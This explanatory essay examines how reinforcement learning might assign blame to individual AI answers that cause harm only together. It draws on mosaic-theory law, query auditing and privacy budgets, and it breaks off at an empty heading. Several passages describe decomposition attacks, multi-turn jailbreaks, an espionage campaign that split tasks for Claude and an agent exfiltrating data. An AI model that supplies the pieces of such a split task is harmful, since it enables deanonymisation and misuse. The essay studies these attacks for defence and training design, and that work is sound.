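# Assigning blame to individual AI answers when only their combination does harm

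## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it so that well-scored behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to make their models helpful and to make them decline dangerous requests. The method assumes that a person or another program can score behaviour sensibly, which is a fair assumption for most harmful behaviour. For example, anyone who reads working instructions for a poison can see that the model should have refused.

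Combined harm is harm that a set of answers makes possible although no single answer would do it alone. An answer is one complete response by a model to one request, and a turn is a request together with its answer, as a step in a conversation. A grader who reads such answers one at a time will find no fault with any of them, yet the set should get a bad score. Training can change a set only by changing how likely the model is to give each answer in it. The bad score therefore has to be assigned to individual answers that were each fine alone, and it is not obvious which of them should receive it or how much.

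### How scores change a model

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat. The thermostat measures the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule for choosing on or off at each temperature. The policy starts out random and becomes sensible over many rounds of trial and error. With a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the answer, and the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible answer some probability. The reward is a number, which often comes from a second model trained to predict what people prefer.

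A raw reward is hard to interpret. A score of 0.7 is good on a question where the model usually gets 0.4, and poor where it usually gets 0.9. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, and what remains is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected reward in s averaged over the actions the policy might take. The training step multiplies the advantage by the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make the action more likely. A positive advantage therefore raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero.

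As a toy case, suppose a model answers a request 80% of the time and declines it 20% of the time, with one adjustable number θ controlling the split through the logistic function. The model answers and receives an advantage of −0.5. With a step size of 1, θ changes by −0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = −0.1, and the probability of answering falls from 80% to about 78%. One such update hardly matters, but thousands in the same direction will turn an answer into a refusal. The update is the same whether or not the answer contributed to the bad result, so the model becomes less willing to answer even if something elsewhere in the conversation caused the −0.5.

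In the standard training arrangement for chatbots, Lambert explains, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Harm that takes three answers to produce therefore cannot register in training. Developers can instead treat a whole conversation as one episode, but then they face the old difficulty of working out how much each answer contributed to the result.

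Assigning blame for a bad result is a form of credit assignment, which means working out how much each action contributed to a later result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys the problem in language models, some of which now work as agents through 10 to 100 or more turns before anyone scores the result. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 spoils the task, a single score at the end penalises dozens of correct later steps as heavily as the mistake.

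Zhang's example is difficult, but it contains a wrong tool call that a better method might find. When answers do harm only in combination, there may be no mistake to find, because each answer would have been right for nearly anyone else who asked. The task is then to divide blame for a harm the answers caused together, and methods built to locate errors may not be able to do that.

### What counts as combined harm

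*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines the problem formally. Requests q₁ to qₖ together accomplish a harmful aim h, but no single qᵢ does. The same definition applies unchanged to answers.

Parts that are safe individually can be unsafe together, and this is easy to prove. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves it with two agents, one holding capability u₁ and the other u₂, and a single rule by which u₁ and u₂ jointly yield something forbidden. Neither agent can reach the forbidden result alone, but the pair can. Spera acknowledges that this is well known in logic programming, and that computer security has for decades studied the same effect in permissions that look harmless but combine to allow illicit access. The same framework also defines a notion that matters for blame, the minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set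 that becomes safe if any one member is removed. Without the minimality condition, a set of answers that are safe individually and unsafe together would still qualify after someone added a remark about the weather. This is acceptable for raising an alarm but not for assigning penalties, because the weather answer would receive a share.

### The anonymous reviewer

One small example will serve throughout. The author of an anonymous review belongs to a club of 1,000 members. An asker wants the name, and has a membership list that gives everyone's district, birth year, occupation and employer. A model with access to the reviewer's file will not name the reviewer, but it does answer ordinary questions. Its first answer gives the reviewer's district, its second the birth year and its third the occupation. The list is laid out so evenly that each fact cuts the candidates tenfold, whatever the order:

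| What the asker has learned | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| Any one of the three facts | 100 |
| Any two | 10 |
| All three | 1 |

No answer identifies anyone by itself, and no pair does either. The three together form a minimal unsafe set. Whichever answer happens to come last takes the list from ten names to one and so looks like the culprit, although the three facts are interchangeable. (This is why one well-known way of sharing out blame, the Shapley value, averages over every order in which the contributors could have arrived.)

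In a variant, the model gives a fourth answer, which names the reviewer's employer. The employer narrows this list exactly as the occupation does, because the reviewer is a pilot, all the club's pilots fly for one airline, and that airline employs no other member. If either the occupation or the employer were withheld, the asker could still find the name. Withholding both would leave ten candidates. There are therefore two minimal unsafe sets, which share the district and birth year and differ only in whether they include the occupation or the employer. Any rule for assigning blame has to handle this overlap, and the obvious rules handle it quite differently.

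### Attacks, mosaics and double uses

In a decomposition attack, someone divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for cases in which language models answer such requests. The definition requires intent, meaning that a person, or a program acting for one, knows what the pieces are for. Decomposition attacks also happen outside laboratories. Anthropic has described an espionage campaign whose operators broke their attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks for its model Claude.

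The mosaic effect is the disclosure of something sensitive by combining pieces that are not sensitive on their own. The idea comes from American intelligence and secrecy law. The current federal wording is in the Office of Management and Budget's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), a memorandum on open government data that remains in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance*. The memorandum defines the risk as a released dataset compromising a protected interest, such as privacy or national security, once someone combines it with other available information. The effect does not require an attacker, since three people could ask about the reviewer out of idle curiosity and still produce a mosaic if their notes were later brought together.

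Dual-use information serves both legitimate and harmful ends, which makes the pieces of a harmful task hard to penalise. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 91 tasks that language models refuse when asked directly, identified the 365 pieces of functionality those tasks need, and collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces. A model that learns to withhold such answers will withhold them from honest people too. This failure is called over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

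A decomposition attack differs from a multi-turn jailbreak, in which a user works on a model over several turns until it gives a plainly harmful answer it should have refused. One can ask how much the earlier turns helped, but the last answer deserves a bad score on its own, and a competent grader will give it one. Glukhov and colleagues separate the two cases by what counts as success. A jailbreak succeeds if the model outputs a forbidden text, whereas the success of a decomposition attack is a matter of degree and depends on how much the asker has learned from permitted texts. That amount is called leakage, defined as how far the answers move the asker's belief towards something they should not learn.

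The distinction is less clear when models act as well as talk. In the worked example that Pramod and colleagues use, an agent follows a series of instructions and ends by sending stolen data to an outside address. The literature classes this as a decomposition attack, which is reasonable given the user's method. But the final action looks bad to anybody who has read the transcript, and penalizing it would not be unfair. Results from agent benchmarks like this therefore apply only partly to the reviewer's case, where the last answer is as innocuous as the first.

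### Where the pieces meet

How much a trainer can do about any of this depends on where the answers come together.

Blame is easiest to assign within a single conversation, because the trainer has the full transcript, in order, and can score it as a whole. The request that makes the harm achievable can also be labeled. Pramod and colleagues start from 582 harmful sequences of three to thirteen requests (the median is seven), each with such a label. In the reviewer example, the label would go on the third question. The trainer cannot see what the asker does after the conversation, but at least knows that one party has received all three facts. Even that is an assumption, since people share screens and accounts, though it is a mild one.

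The problem becomes serious when the answers are spread over several conversations or accounts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a threat report on people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for things like cover letters, which a model ought to help with, and the fraud became visible only to someone reasoning over many requests. A provider that can follow each user under a stable account may be able to do this with a stateful monitor, which judges a request together with stored evidence from earlier ones.

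One person can use several accounts, however, and several people can share one. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish a linkable group, meaning requests that the service can tell belong together, from an access coalition, meaning requests whose answers actually reach one party. One coalition can span many groups, and one group can contain several unrelated people. Suppose three unconnected accounts ask one question each about the reviewer. They may belong to one person, who now has the name, or to three strangers, each left with a hundred candidates. The service's records can be identical in the two cases, and Sun and colleagues prove that any monitor working only from such records will then make the same decisions in both. The three answers should be scored as bad in the first case and neutral in the second, but a trainer cannot tell from these records which case it is, and a better grader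 would not help. Other evidence might help, such as verified identities or records of how people used the outputs, and the proof does not cover it. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) shows in experiments that answers from separate conversations can be combined, but it does not estimate how often this happens. The frequency in practice is unknown, and estimating it would require privacy-sensitive logs from a live service.

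The other pieces can also be in the asker's memory, a library or another company's model. The memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source" before they release their own. An AI trainer who tried to follow that instruction would have little information to work with. Suppose the asker has already learned the reviewer's district and birth year from a newspaper. A single answer about the reviewer's occupation then completes the identification, and the transcript contains one unremarkable turn. This stretches the definition of combined harm a little, because two of the three pieces were never answers, but the model's contribution is the same as before.

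In this case the trainer doesn't know what the asker already knew. Glukhov and colleagues could measure this because the asker in their experiments was itself a language model. They compared the probability it gave to the correct option of a multiple-choice question before and after it consulted the other model. A trainer can't do this with a member of the public, and so has to assume some level of prior knowledge. The assumption matters a good deal, because the occupation is harmless to reveal to an asker who knows nothing but gives away the name to one who has read the newspaper.

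### Three ways of handing out the score

Most published training methods for conversations use one of three schemes. An outcome-level reward is one score for the whole conversation, applied to every answer in it, so the answers giving the district, the birth year and the occupation would all be rewarded or penalized equally. A turn-level reward is a separate score for each turn, which can avoid penalizing a turn that didn't contribute to the harm only if whoever sets the scores can tell that it didn't. Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if one answer had been removed or replaced. Zhang points out that its value depends on the replacement chosen, so comparing the occupation answer with a refusal measures something different from comparing it with a vaguer answer ("works in transport").

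## The mosaic argument in intelligence and secrecy law

Officials who release government records faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. They answer one request at a time and seldom know what the requester already has, but they must decide whether to withhold a harmless-looking page because of what someone could learn by combining it with other information. Over the past fifty years, American courts and presidents have developed rules for such cases, and the rules differ in where they place the blame.

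### Harmless pieces as secrets

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) employee who wanted to publish an exposé of the agency. The judges reasoned that judging the importance of one item of information often requires knowing many others, so "what may seem trivial to the uninformed" could matter a great deal to someone with a broad view of the scene. If that is right, a judge who reads a single document lacks that broad view and has little ground for overruling the agency.

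The image of the mosaic became prominent with *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued the National Security Agency (NSA) and others, alleging that the NSA had intercepted their international calls and cables under two programs, Minaret and Shamrock, and they wanted the government to disclose whether it had. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The trial judge dismissed the claims about Minaret but let those about Shamrock go ahead because much about that program was already public. The appeals court in Washington reversed the Shamrock decision. The public information did not reveal who the targets were, and the judges thought that identifying them would help a foreign intelligence service understand how the NSA worked. They described modern intelligence as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic"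 than to cloak-and-dagger work. The protesters lost because they could not prove their case without the evidence.

The disputed fact was small, a yes or no for each protester. The case also shows that earlier disclosures can count for or against further secrecy. The trial judge thought the leaks had made further secrecy about Shamrock pointless, but the appeals court thought the remaining fact would help fill a gap in what the public knew.

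The argument reached the Supreme Court in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. The requesters sought the names of the institutions and researchers behind MKULTRA, a CIA program of research into controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold both. A university's name is hardly a secret, but a reader who knew about the project might use it to identify the researcher. The ruling rested on a statute that made the CIA's director responsible for protecting intelligence sources, so the agency could withhold the university's name even if it was not classified. The Court largely let the director judge which details were risky.

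Judges have deferred to agencies in much the same way since. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, an agency that withholds records as classified submits sworn statements, and it will probably win if they are plausible, reasonably specific and logically connected to the exemption. A court generally looks no further unless other evidence contradicts the statements or suggests bad faith. In practice, an agency can win without showing that any adversary holds the other pieces. According to Just Security, an online law forum, the government has used the mosaic argument more often since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Justice Department relied on it to withhold the names of people detained in the investigation of those attacks, and the appeals court in Washington accepted the argument in 2003.

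### Classification by compilation

Presidents have set a separate rule for classifying documents. Under section 1.7(e) of *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), usually cited as Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship". The association must meet the ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

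The ordinary standards for classifying information are fairly demanding on paper. The decision must be made by an official with the authority to classify. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The official must also determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the official must leave the information unclassified, although the order gives nobody a right to enforce this in court.

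Suppose the person is a confidential intelligence source rather than an anonymous reviewer, whose identity wouldn't concern national security. The district, birth year and occupation are each unclassified, but a file that contains all three and the membership list links a name to secret work. No single item does that, and an official could easily describe the damage, so the file qualifies for classification. A file with the list and only two of the facts leaves ten candidates and probably doesn't qualify, though an official might argue that a one-in-ten chance of exposure is enough damage.

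It is less clear how to treat a file that holds all three facts without the list. The file describes a person without naming them, and it is dangerous only in the hands of a reader who already has the list. Section 1.7(e) does not specify how much outside knowledge an official should assume a reader has.

The order appears to be still in force as written. Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from September 2026, describes classification as governed almost exclusively by executive order and links to this one, and there is no sign of a replacement. According to the article, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures. In derivative decisions, staff carry over markings from existing documents or follow a guide, so they probably can't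 easily tell what an item would reveal when combined with others they have never seen.

The Defense Department now wants to automate some of this work. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on an October memorandum ordering a small trial, within six months, of an AI-based system that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. The article mentions the mosaic problem as one of the risks, because faster declassification could give adversaries more pieces to combine.

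### Where the blame falls

Under the reasoning in *Halkin*, an agency may withhold every piece, because any of them might be the one an adversary lacks. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on open data requires agencies to check what is already public before they release data, so the blame falls on the piece that would complete the picture. *Sims* is similar, because the Court imagined a reader who knew about MKULTRA and needed only the university's name. Under Section 1.7(e), the blame falls on the compilation rather than the individual items.

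The three approaches treat questions about the reviewer as follows.

| Blame falls on | A stranger asks for one fact | One asker tries to collect all three |
|---|---|---|
| Every piece | Refused | Refused at the first question |
| The completing piece | Answered | Refused at the third question |
| The compilation | Answered | Depends on whether three answers to one person count as a compilation |

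Withholding every piece protects the reviewer no matter what the asker already knows. But it means refusing to tell a stranger the district even if they would still have a hundred candidates after learning it, and also withholding facts that narrow the list far less. Lawyers call this overclassification when it involves documents, and it is similar to over-refusal.

If only the completing piece is at fault, most strangers get their answers, but the order of the questions determines which fact the model withholds. If someone asks for the district and birth year first, the model refuses to give the occupation. If they ask for the occupation and birth year first, it refuses to give the district. In the variant with the employer, the order also determines how many facts the model withholds. After giving the district and birth year, it has to withhold both the occupation and the employer, since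 either would identify the reviewer. If it gives the occupation, employer and district first, ten candidates remain and it has to withhold only the birth year.

The compilation rule handles the overlap between occupation and employer more neatly. A file with the list, the district, the occupation and the employer stays unclassified, but adding the birth year makes it classifiable. However, section 1.7(e) does not require officials to find the smallest harmful set, so a file that also contained irrelevant material, such as the reviewer's remarks about the weather, could be classified whole. Section 1.6(c) requires agencies to mark which portions of a classified document are classified, but in a pure compilation every portion is unclassified, so the markings cannot show which items combine to cause the harm.

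The compilation rule is also hard to apply to conversations. An agency can restrict access to a file while leaving the individual items in it unrestricted. Only the asker holds the compilation of a model's answers, and the model can prevent that compilation only by withholding one of the answers. The rule correctly identifies the harmful set but doesn't help in choosing which answer to withhold.

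### Pozen's criticism and the government's case

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, wrote the first detailed study of these cases, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). Pozen considered the theory essentially valid, since adversaries do combine scraps of information, but he objected to how agencies used it. A speculative mosaic claim is unfalsifiable, because a requester cannot show that no adversary holds a matching piece. The argument also has no natural limit, since almost any record might be part of some mosaic, and agencies can therefore use it to withhold records that are merely embarrassing. Pozen found that in more than thirty years only one court hearing a FOIA case had rejected a mosaic defence.

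That count is weaker evidence than it looks. Judges defer to agencies in most national security cases, so the government might have won many of these on other grounds, and its record of wins doesn't show how many of the claims were false. It does suggest that courts had no working method for telling a sound claim from an empty one. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) similarly traces the disagreement to how the theory is used. The theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but lawyers usually offer it as an argument for doing something, such as withholding a record.

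Suppose an official says that the district "could help identify" the reviewer. Anyone with the membership list can check this claim. But if the official won't say whether any such list exists, the same words would justify withholding any detail about the reviewer, however trivial. A testable claim would specify the other pieces of information, who might plausibly have them, and how much that person would learn by combining them. Formal measures of leakage try to capture this last quantity.

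The government argues mainly that intelligence officers know more about the other pieces, and about what foreign services collect, than a judge reading one document. Officers can't easily explain their reasoning in public, because naming the missing pieces would help an adversary find them. Mistaken releases are also hard to reverse. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency that wants to reclassify a released item must, among other things, be able to recover it without drawing undue attention to it, which is rarely possible once the item is online.

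Pozen's remedy of closer scrutiny by judges answers part of this. A judge can read disputed records in private, so the agency can explain its claim in detail without revealing the explanation to an adversary. FOIA Wiki describes a case in which a court did so and found that the FBI had wrongly removed unclassified information from a document about a public seminar. But a mosaic claim would be harder to check, because the document may look harmless even when the claim is sound. The agency would also have to show the judge the related pieces of information, and the judge would still depend on the agency's account of what an adversary has.

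Congress may widen the agencies' options. In June 2026 the Defense Department proposed a provision, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain national security information*, that would let the secretary withhold some unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities in defence operations. The secretary would first have to determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the harm. The draft does not mention mosaics, but it would let the department individually withhold some of the items that section 1.7(e) leaves unclassified. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined other organisations in urging Congress to reject the proposal, arguing that such broad discretion could lead the department to put avoiding embarrassment ahead of accountability.

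### The argument turned on the police

Defendants later used the same reasoning to limit what the state may collect. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. Courts had traditionally judged each step of an investigation separately. Following a car along a public road was not a search, so following it a hundred times was not a search either.

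*United States v. Maynard* (2010) broke with this. Police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, and the appeals court in Washington held that the tracking as a whole was a search, because a sequence of movements can reveal more than the same movements viewed individually. The court drew on national security cases in which the government had made the same argument. The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012) on the narrower ground that officers had physically attached the tracker to the car. But five justices signed concurring opinions that considered the surveillance as a whole.

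Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, objected that year that the mosaic approach would force courts to answer a long list of new questions. They would have to decide how many days of monitoring make a search, and whether to count a tracker used on Monday together with a camera used on Tuesday. If the monitoring became an unlawful search on day 20, they would also have to decide whether to throw out what the police learned on day 3. The monitoring on day 3 was lawful when it happened, so this is the same problem as assigning blame to an AI answer that did no harm by itself. Kerr expected technology to change faster than judges could answer these questions, and wanted them to keep judging each step separately and adjust the rules for those steps.

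Justice Alito's concurrence in *Jones* offers a partial reply. A court can see that four weeks is too long without fixing the exact limit. The reply is reasonable for the police, because officers who are unsure can apply for a warrant. This doesn't establish which of the 28 days was at fault, but a court that suppresses all of the tracking evidence doesn't need to single one out. Justice Sotomayor would also have considered the quantity and kind of information gathered, so even brief monitoring might count as a search.

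In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court moved closer to the mosaic view. It held that police conduct a search when they obtain records of the cell towers a suspect's phone has used, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". Seven days of records were enough to count as a search, and the Court did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

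Lower courts then bore out some of Kerr's worry. In 2018 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that police had not conducted a search by watching a defendant's backyard through a fixed camera on a neighbouring property. A year later a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that officers had conducted a search by filming a house from a utility pole. Unlike the first camera, the second could zoom and produced a searchable log, but it is hard to draw a rule from the two cases. An appeals court eventually allowed the Massachusetts evidence, with its judges evenly split on whether a search had taken place.

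The Supreme Court took up the question of short periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of a credit union. Google first supplied anonymous data covering half an hour on either side of the robbery. It then gave two hours of data for a shorter list of phones, and finally the names linked to three of them. This resembles the way the club's membership list was narrowed, with the identifying answer coming last. An appeals panel had ruled that obtaining two hours of location data was not a search.

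The justices split six to three, according to Macdonald (2026) in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. The Supreme Court reasoned that even short monitoring can expose a person's family, political and religious ties, and that the amendment's protection has never depended on an intrusion first going too far. It found this especially sensible where police can pick the slice they want from an all-encompassing database. The Court treated the acquisition of the location data as the search, which therefore began before Google handed over any names.

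Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that it may in practice end the mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment law, because a court doesn't have to add up days of data if obtaining a few hours of it is already a search. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision narrow and incremental. Kerr had supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), arguing that obtaining the records was probably not a search of Chatrie's papers. He called the result surprising and the opinion expansive in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*.

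For location records, at least, *Chatrie* largely removes the need to say when a series of lawful steps becomes a search, because it protects short series too. This solution works because a few hours of someone's movements can be sensitive on their own, unlike a district or an occupation, and because police can still get the data if they justify the request to a judge. Where each piece is harmless alone and the only alternative to an answer is a refusal, protecting every piece has much greater drawbacks, and Kerr's question about where to draw the line must be answered again.

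## Measuring what each answer gives away

Courts have mostly left agencies to judge how much one more piece adds to a mosaic. Statisticians and computer scientists tried to calculate that amount while working on a narrower problem, how to keep statistical databases from revealing facts about individuals. These databases hold records about people, such as a hospital's patients, and answer questions about groups of them. The hospital wants researchers to learn how common a disease is without learning who has it.

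### When permitted questions reveal a record

Allowing only questions about large groups fails as a safeguard, as Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*. Suppose everyone knows that Mr. X is in a medical database. Someone asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both counts cover nearly the whole database, but the difference between them shows whether X has the trait. Neither count reveals this alone, and there is no reason to blame one more than the other.

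The keeper could instead check each new question against the history and refuse any answer that would complete a disclosure. This is called query auditing, and in effect it automates the completing-piece rule. Dwork objects that this is computationally infeasible and that a refusal can itself disclose information.

*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, uses an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim to show how a refusal can reveal secret data. A database holds three secret numbers. The asker learns that they add up to 15 and then asks for the largest, which the auditor refuses to give because the answer would reveal a secret number. If the largest were more than 5, say 7, the asker could not tell which of the three it was, so the auditor would have answered. The largest cannot be less than 5, because the sum would then be less than 15. The refusal therefore tells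 the asker that the largest is 5, which means all three numbers are 5.

The same thing can happen to the anonymous reviewer. Once the asker knows the district and birth year, ten candidates remain. Suppose the model refuses to give the reviewer's occupation only when it would single out one of them. On the evenly laid-out list, all ten have different occupations, so the model would refuse whoever the reviewer was, and the refusal reveals nothing. But if nine were teachers and one was a pilot, the model would answer "teacher" for any of the nine and refuse only for the pilot, so a refusal would identify the pilot as the reviewer.

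As a remedy, *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed an auditor that decides whether to refuse by looking only at the earlier questions, the replies to them and the new question. The asker has the same information and could have predicted the decision, so the asker learns nothing new from a refusal. This auditor has to refuse more often. When the sum is 15, all three numbers might be 5, so the auditor must refuse to give the largest even when it is 7. Likewise, the model would have to withhold the occupation even when the reviewer was one of the nine teachers. *Simulatable auditing* dealt with sums and maxima separately, and *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later proposed a method for questions that mix sums, maxima, minima and other statistics.

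A trainer who treats every refusal as harmless will therefore sometimes be wrong. Refusals can also reveal information more directly. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) counted 52 leaks of a protected value in 895 adversarial trials, and in 27 of those leaks the model quoted the value while declining the request. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless outputs carry some information about it.

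### Privacy budgets

The keeper of a database can add random noise to answers instead of refusing to give them. But if the noise is fresh each time, the asker can repeat a question and average out the noise. Dwork points out that storing the first noisy reply and reusing it doesn't fully solve the problem, since the same question can be worded in many ways. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect of repeated fresh noise in agents. With 16 queries, an adversary reconstructed private values four to five times more accurately when the system kept adding fresh noise than when it added noise once to the underlying values.

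The information given away by answers to unrelated questions also adds up. Suppose each record is a single yes or no, and the noise never moves a count by more than E. Dwork gives a proof that someone who can ask about every possible group can reconstruct the database with at most 4E errors. In a database of 1,000 people, noise of up to 2 would leave at most 8 records wrong. Asking about every group is impractical at that size, but other versions of the result require far fewer questions. In general, according to *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, the more questions the keeper answers, the more noise the answers need.

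Differential privacy turns this trade-off into a budget. Take any two databases D and D′ that are identical except that one contains an extra person's record. A randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.11. The basic composition rule, which *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) sets out with a proof, gives the guarantee for several outputs together:

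ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

Ten answers at 0.1 each add up to 1, which allows a factor of about 2.72. The keeper can set a maximum total in advance, add up the amounts as answers are given, and stop when the total reaches that maximum. Smith (2025), in *Advanced Composition*, notes that this sum is the best general guarantee available under the strict definition. Under a relaxed definition, which tolerates a small extra probability of larger disclosures, the total grows only with the square root of the number of answers. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, worked out how privacy degrades when the asker can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed the method successfully.

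A privacy budget is attractive for assigning blame because an answer's charge doesn't depend on its place in the sequence. If the keeper adds the same amount of noise to both sickle cell counts, they get the same charge, whichever comes first.

The method does not work for the reviewer's case, because differential privacy hides what any one record contributes, and a truthful answer about the reviewer's district reports the contents of one record. That answer is certain if the file lists that district and impossible if it lists another, and no finite ε allows such a difference. To meet the guarantee, the model would sometimes have to give a false district. To measure what truthful answers reveal about a single secret, researchers have instead looked at the asker's beliefs.

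### A formula for leakage

Glukhov and colleagues take a forbidden conclusion, such as the reviewer's name, and compare the probability the asker assigns to it before and after seeing the answers. The simplest measure is the log ratio, log[p(after)/p(before)]. In base 2, the result is in bits, and each doubling of the probability adds one bit.

The plain log ratio has a drawback. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so both score 3.17 bits, although in the second case the asker still gives the right conclusion less than a 1% chance. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply by the final belief:

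leakage = p(after) × log[p(after)/p(before)]

They call this impermissible information leakage. The rise to 0.9 now scores 2.85 bits and the rise to 0.009 scores 0.03. Only forbidden conclusions count, so there is no leakage if the asker becomes certain of something permitted. If the answers mislead the asker and the probability falls, the leakage is negative. Under *Epistemic Privacy*, a framework for auditing databases, a disclosure likewise violates privacy only if it could make someone more confident of the sensitive claim. In an experiment, Glukhov and colleagues found that one language model could become much more confident of correct answers to hazardous questions by drawing on another model's answers, despite safety filters.

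### The reviewer in bits

An asker who has only the membership list assigns the reviewer's name a probability of 1 in 1,000. The two measures then rise as follows.

| Facts the model has given | Belief in the right name | Plain log ratio (bits) | Weighted leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| District | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.03 |
| District and birth year | 0.1 | 6.64 | 0.66 |
| District, birth year and occupation | 1 | 9.97 | 9.97 |

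Suppose a trainer blames each answer for the increase in leakage it causes. Under the plain log ratio, each of the three facts adds 3.32 bits. Under the weighted measure, the district adds 0.03, the birth year 0.63 and the occupation 9.30, so the last answer gets 93% of the blame. Glukhov and colleagues define leakage for a whole set of answers and do not divide blame this way. Taking the differences between rows is just one way to split the leakage among the answers.

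The plain log ratio resembles the legal position that every piece is at fault, since it charges in full for a single fact given to a stranger. The weighted measure charges almost nothing for that fact, but like the completing-piece rule it depends on the order of the questions. If the asker finds out the occupation first and the birth year last, the birth year costs 9.30 bits and the occupation 0.03. (Averaging over all orders, as the Shapley value does, would remove this dependence.)

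The weighted charges also depend on the starting point. If a trainer measures each answer against the asker's belief just before it, rather than the belief at the start of the conversation, the charges are 0.03, 0.33 and 3.32 bits, which add up to 3.69 instead of 9.97. The plain log ratio doesn't have this problem, because its steps add up to the total either way. For an asker who has already read the district and birth year in a newspaper, the same calculation gives the occupation alone 3.32 bits on the weighted measure, a hundred times what it scores for a stranger.

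Both measures correctly give a score of zero to an irrelevant answer, such as a remark about the weather, because it leaves the asker's belief unchanged. They work less well in the variant where the model also names the employer. Whichever of the occupation and the employer comes second scores zero, because the first has already narrowed the list in the same way. A trainer would therefore penalise the occupation in one conversation and the employer in another, even though the model gave the same four facts in both. The zero score also does not mean the second fact was safe to give, since it would have cut the list tenfold if the other had been missing.

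Researchers have begun to track an adversary's beliefs turn by turn in experiments with agents. In one scenario in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), an adversary tried to learn a patient's mental health condition from an agent handling an insurance claim. When it succeeded, its average belief in the right condition rose on most turns, so the information leaked gradually. The adversary sometimes learned a lot even when its final guess was wrong, which a count of successes would miss.

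*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that disclosure came early. Across 970 runs on one group of channels, agents disclosed 311 protected values for the first time, and 60% of these disclosures came between the first and third of the steps the researchers checked, which extended to step 20. The reviewer's case shows the opposite pattern on the weighted measure. But the experiment is weak evidence about when combined harm arises, because it counted protected values, and the reviewer's district, birth year and occupation are not individually protected.

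### Limits on the total

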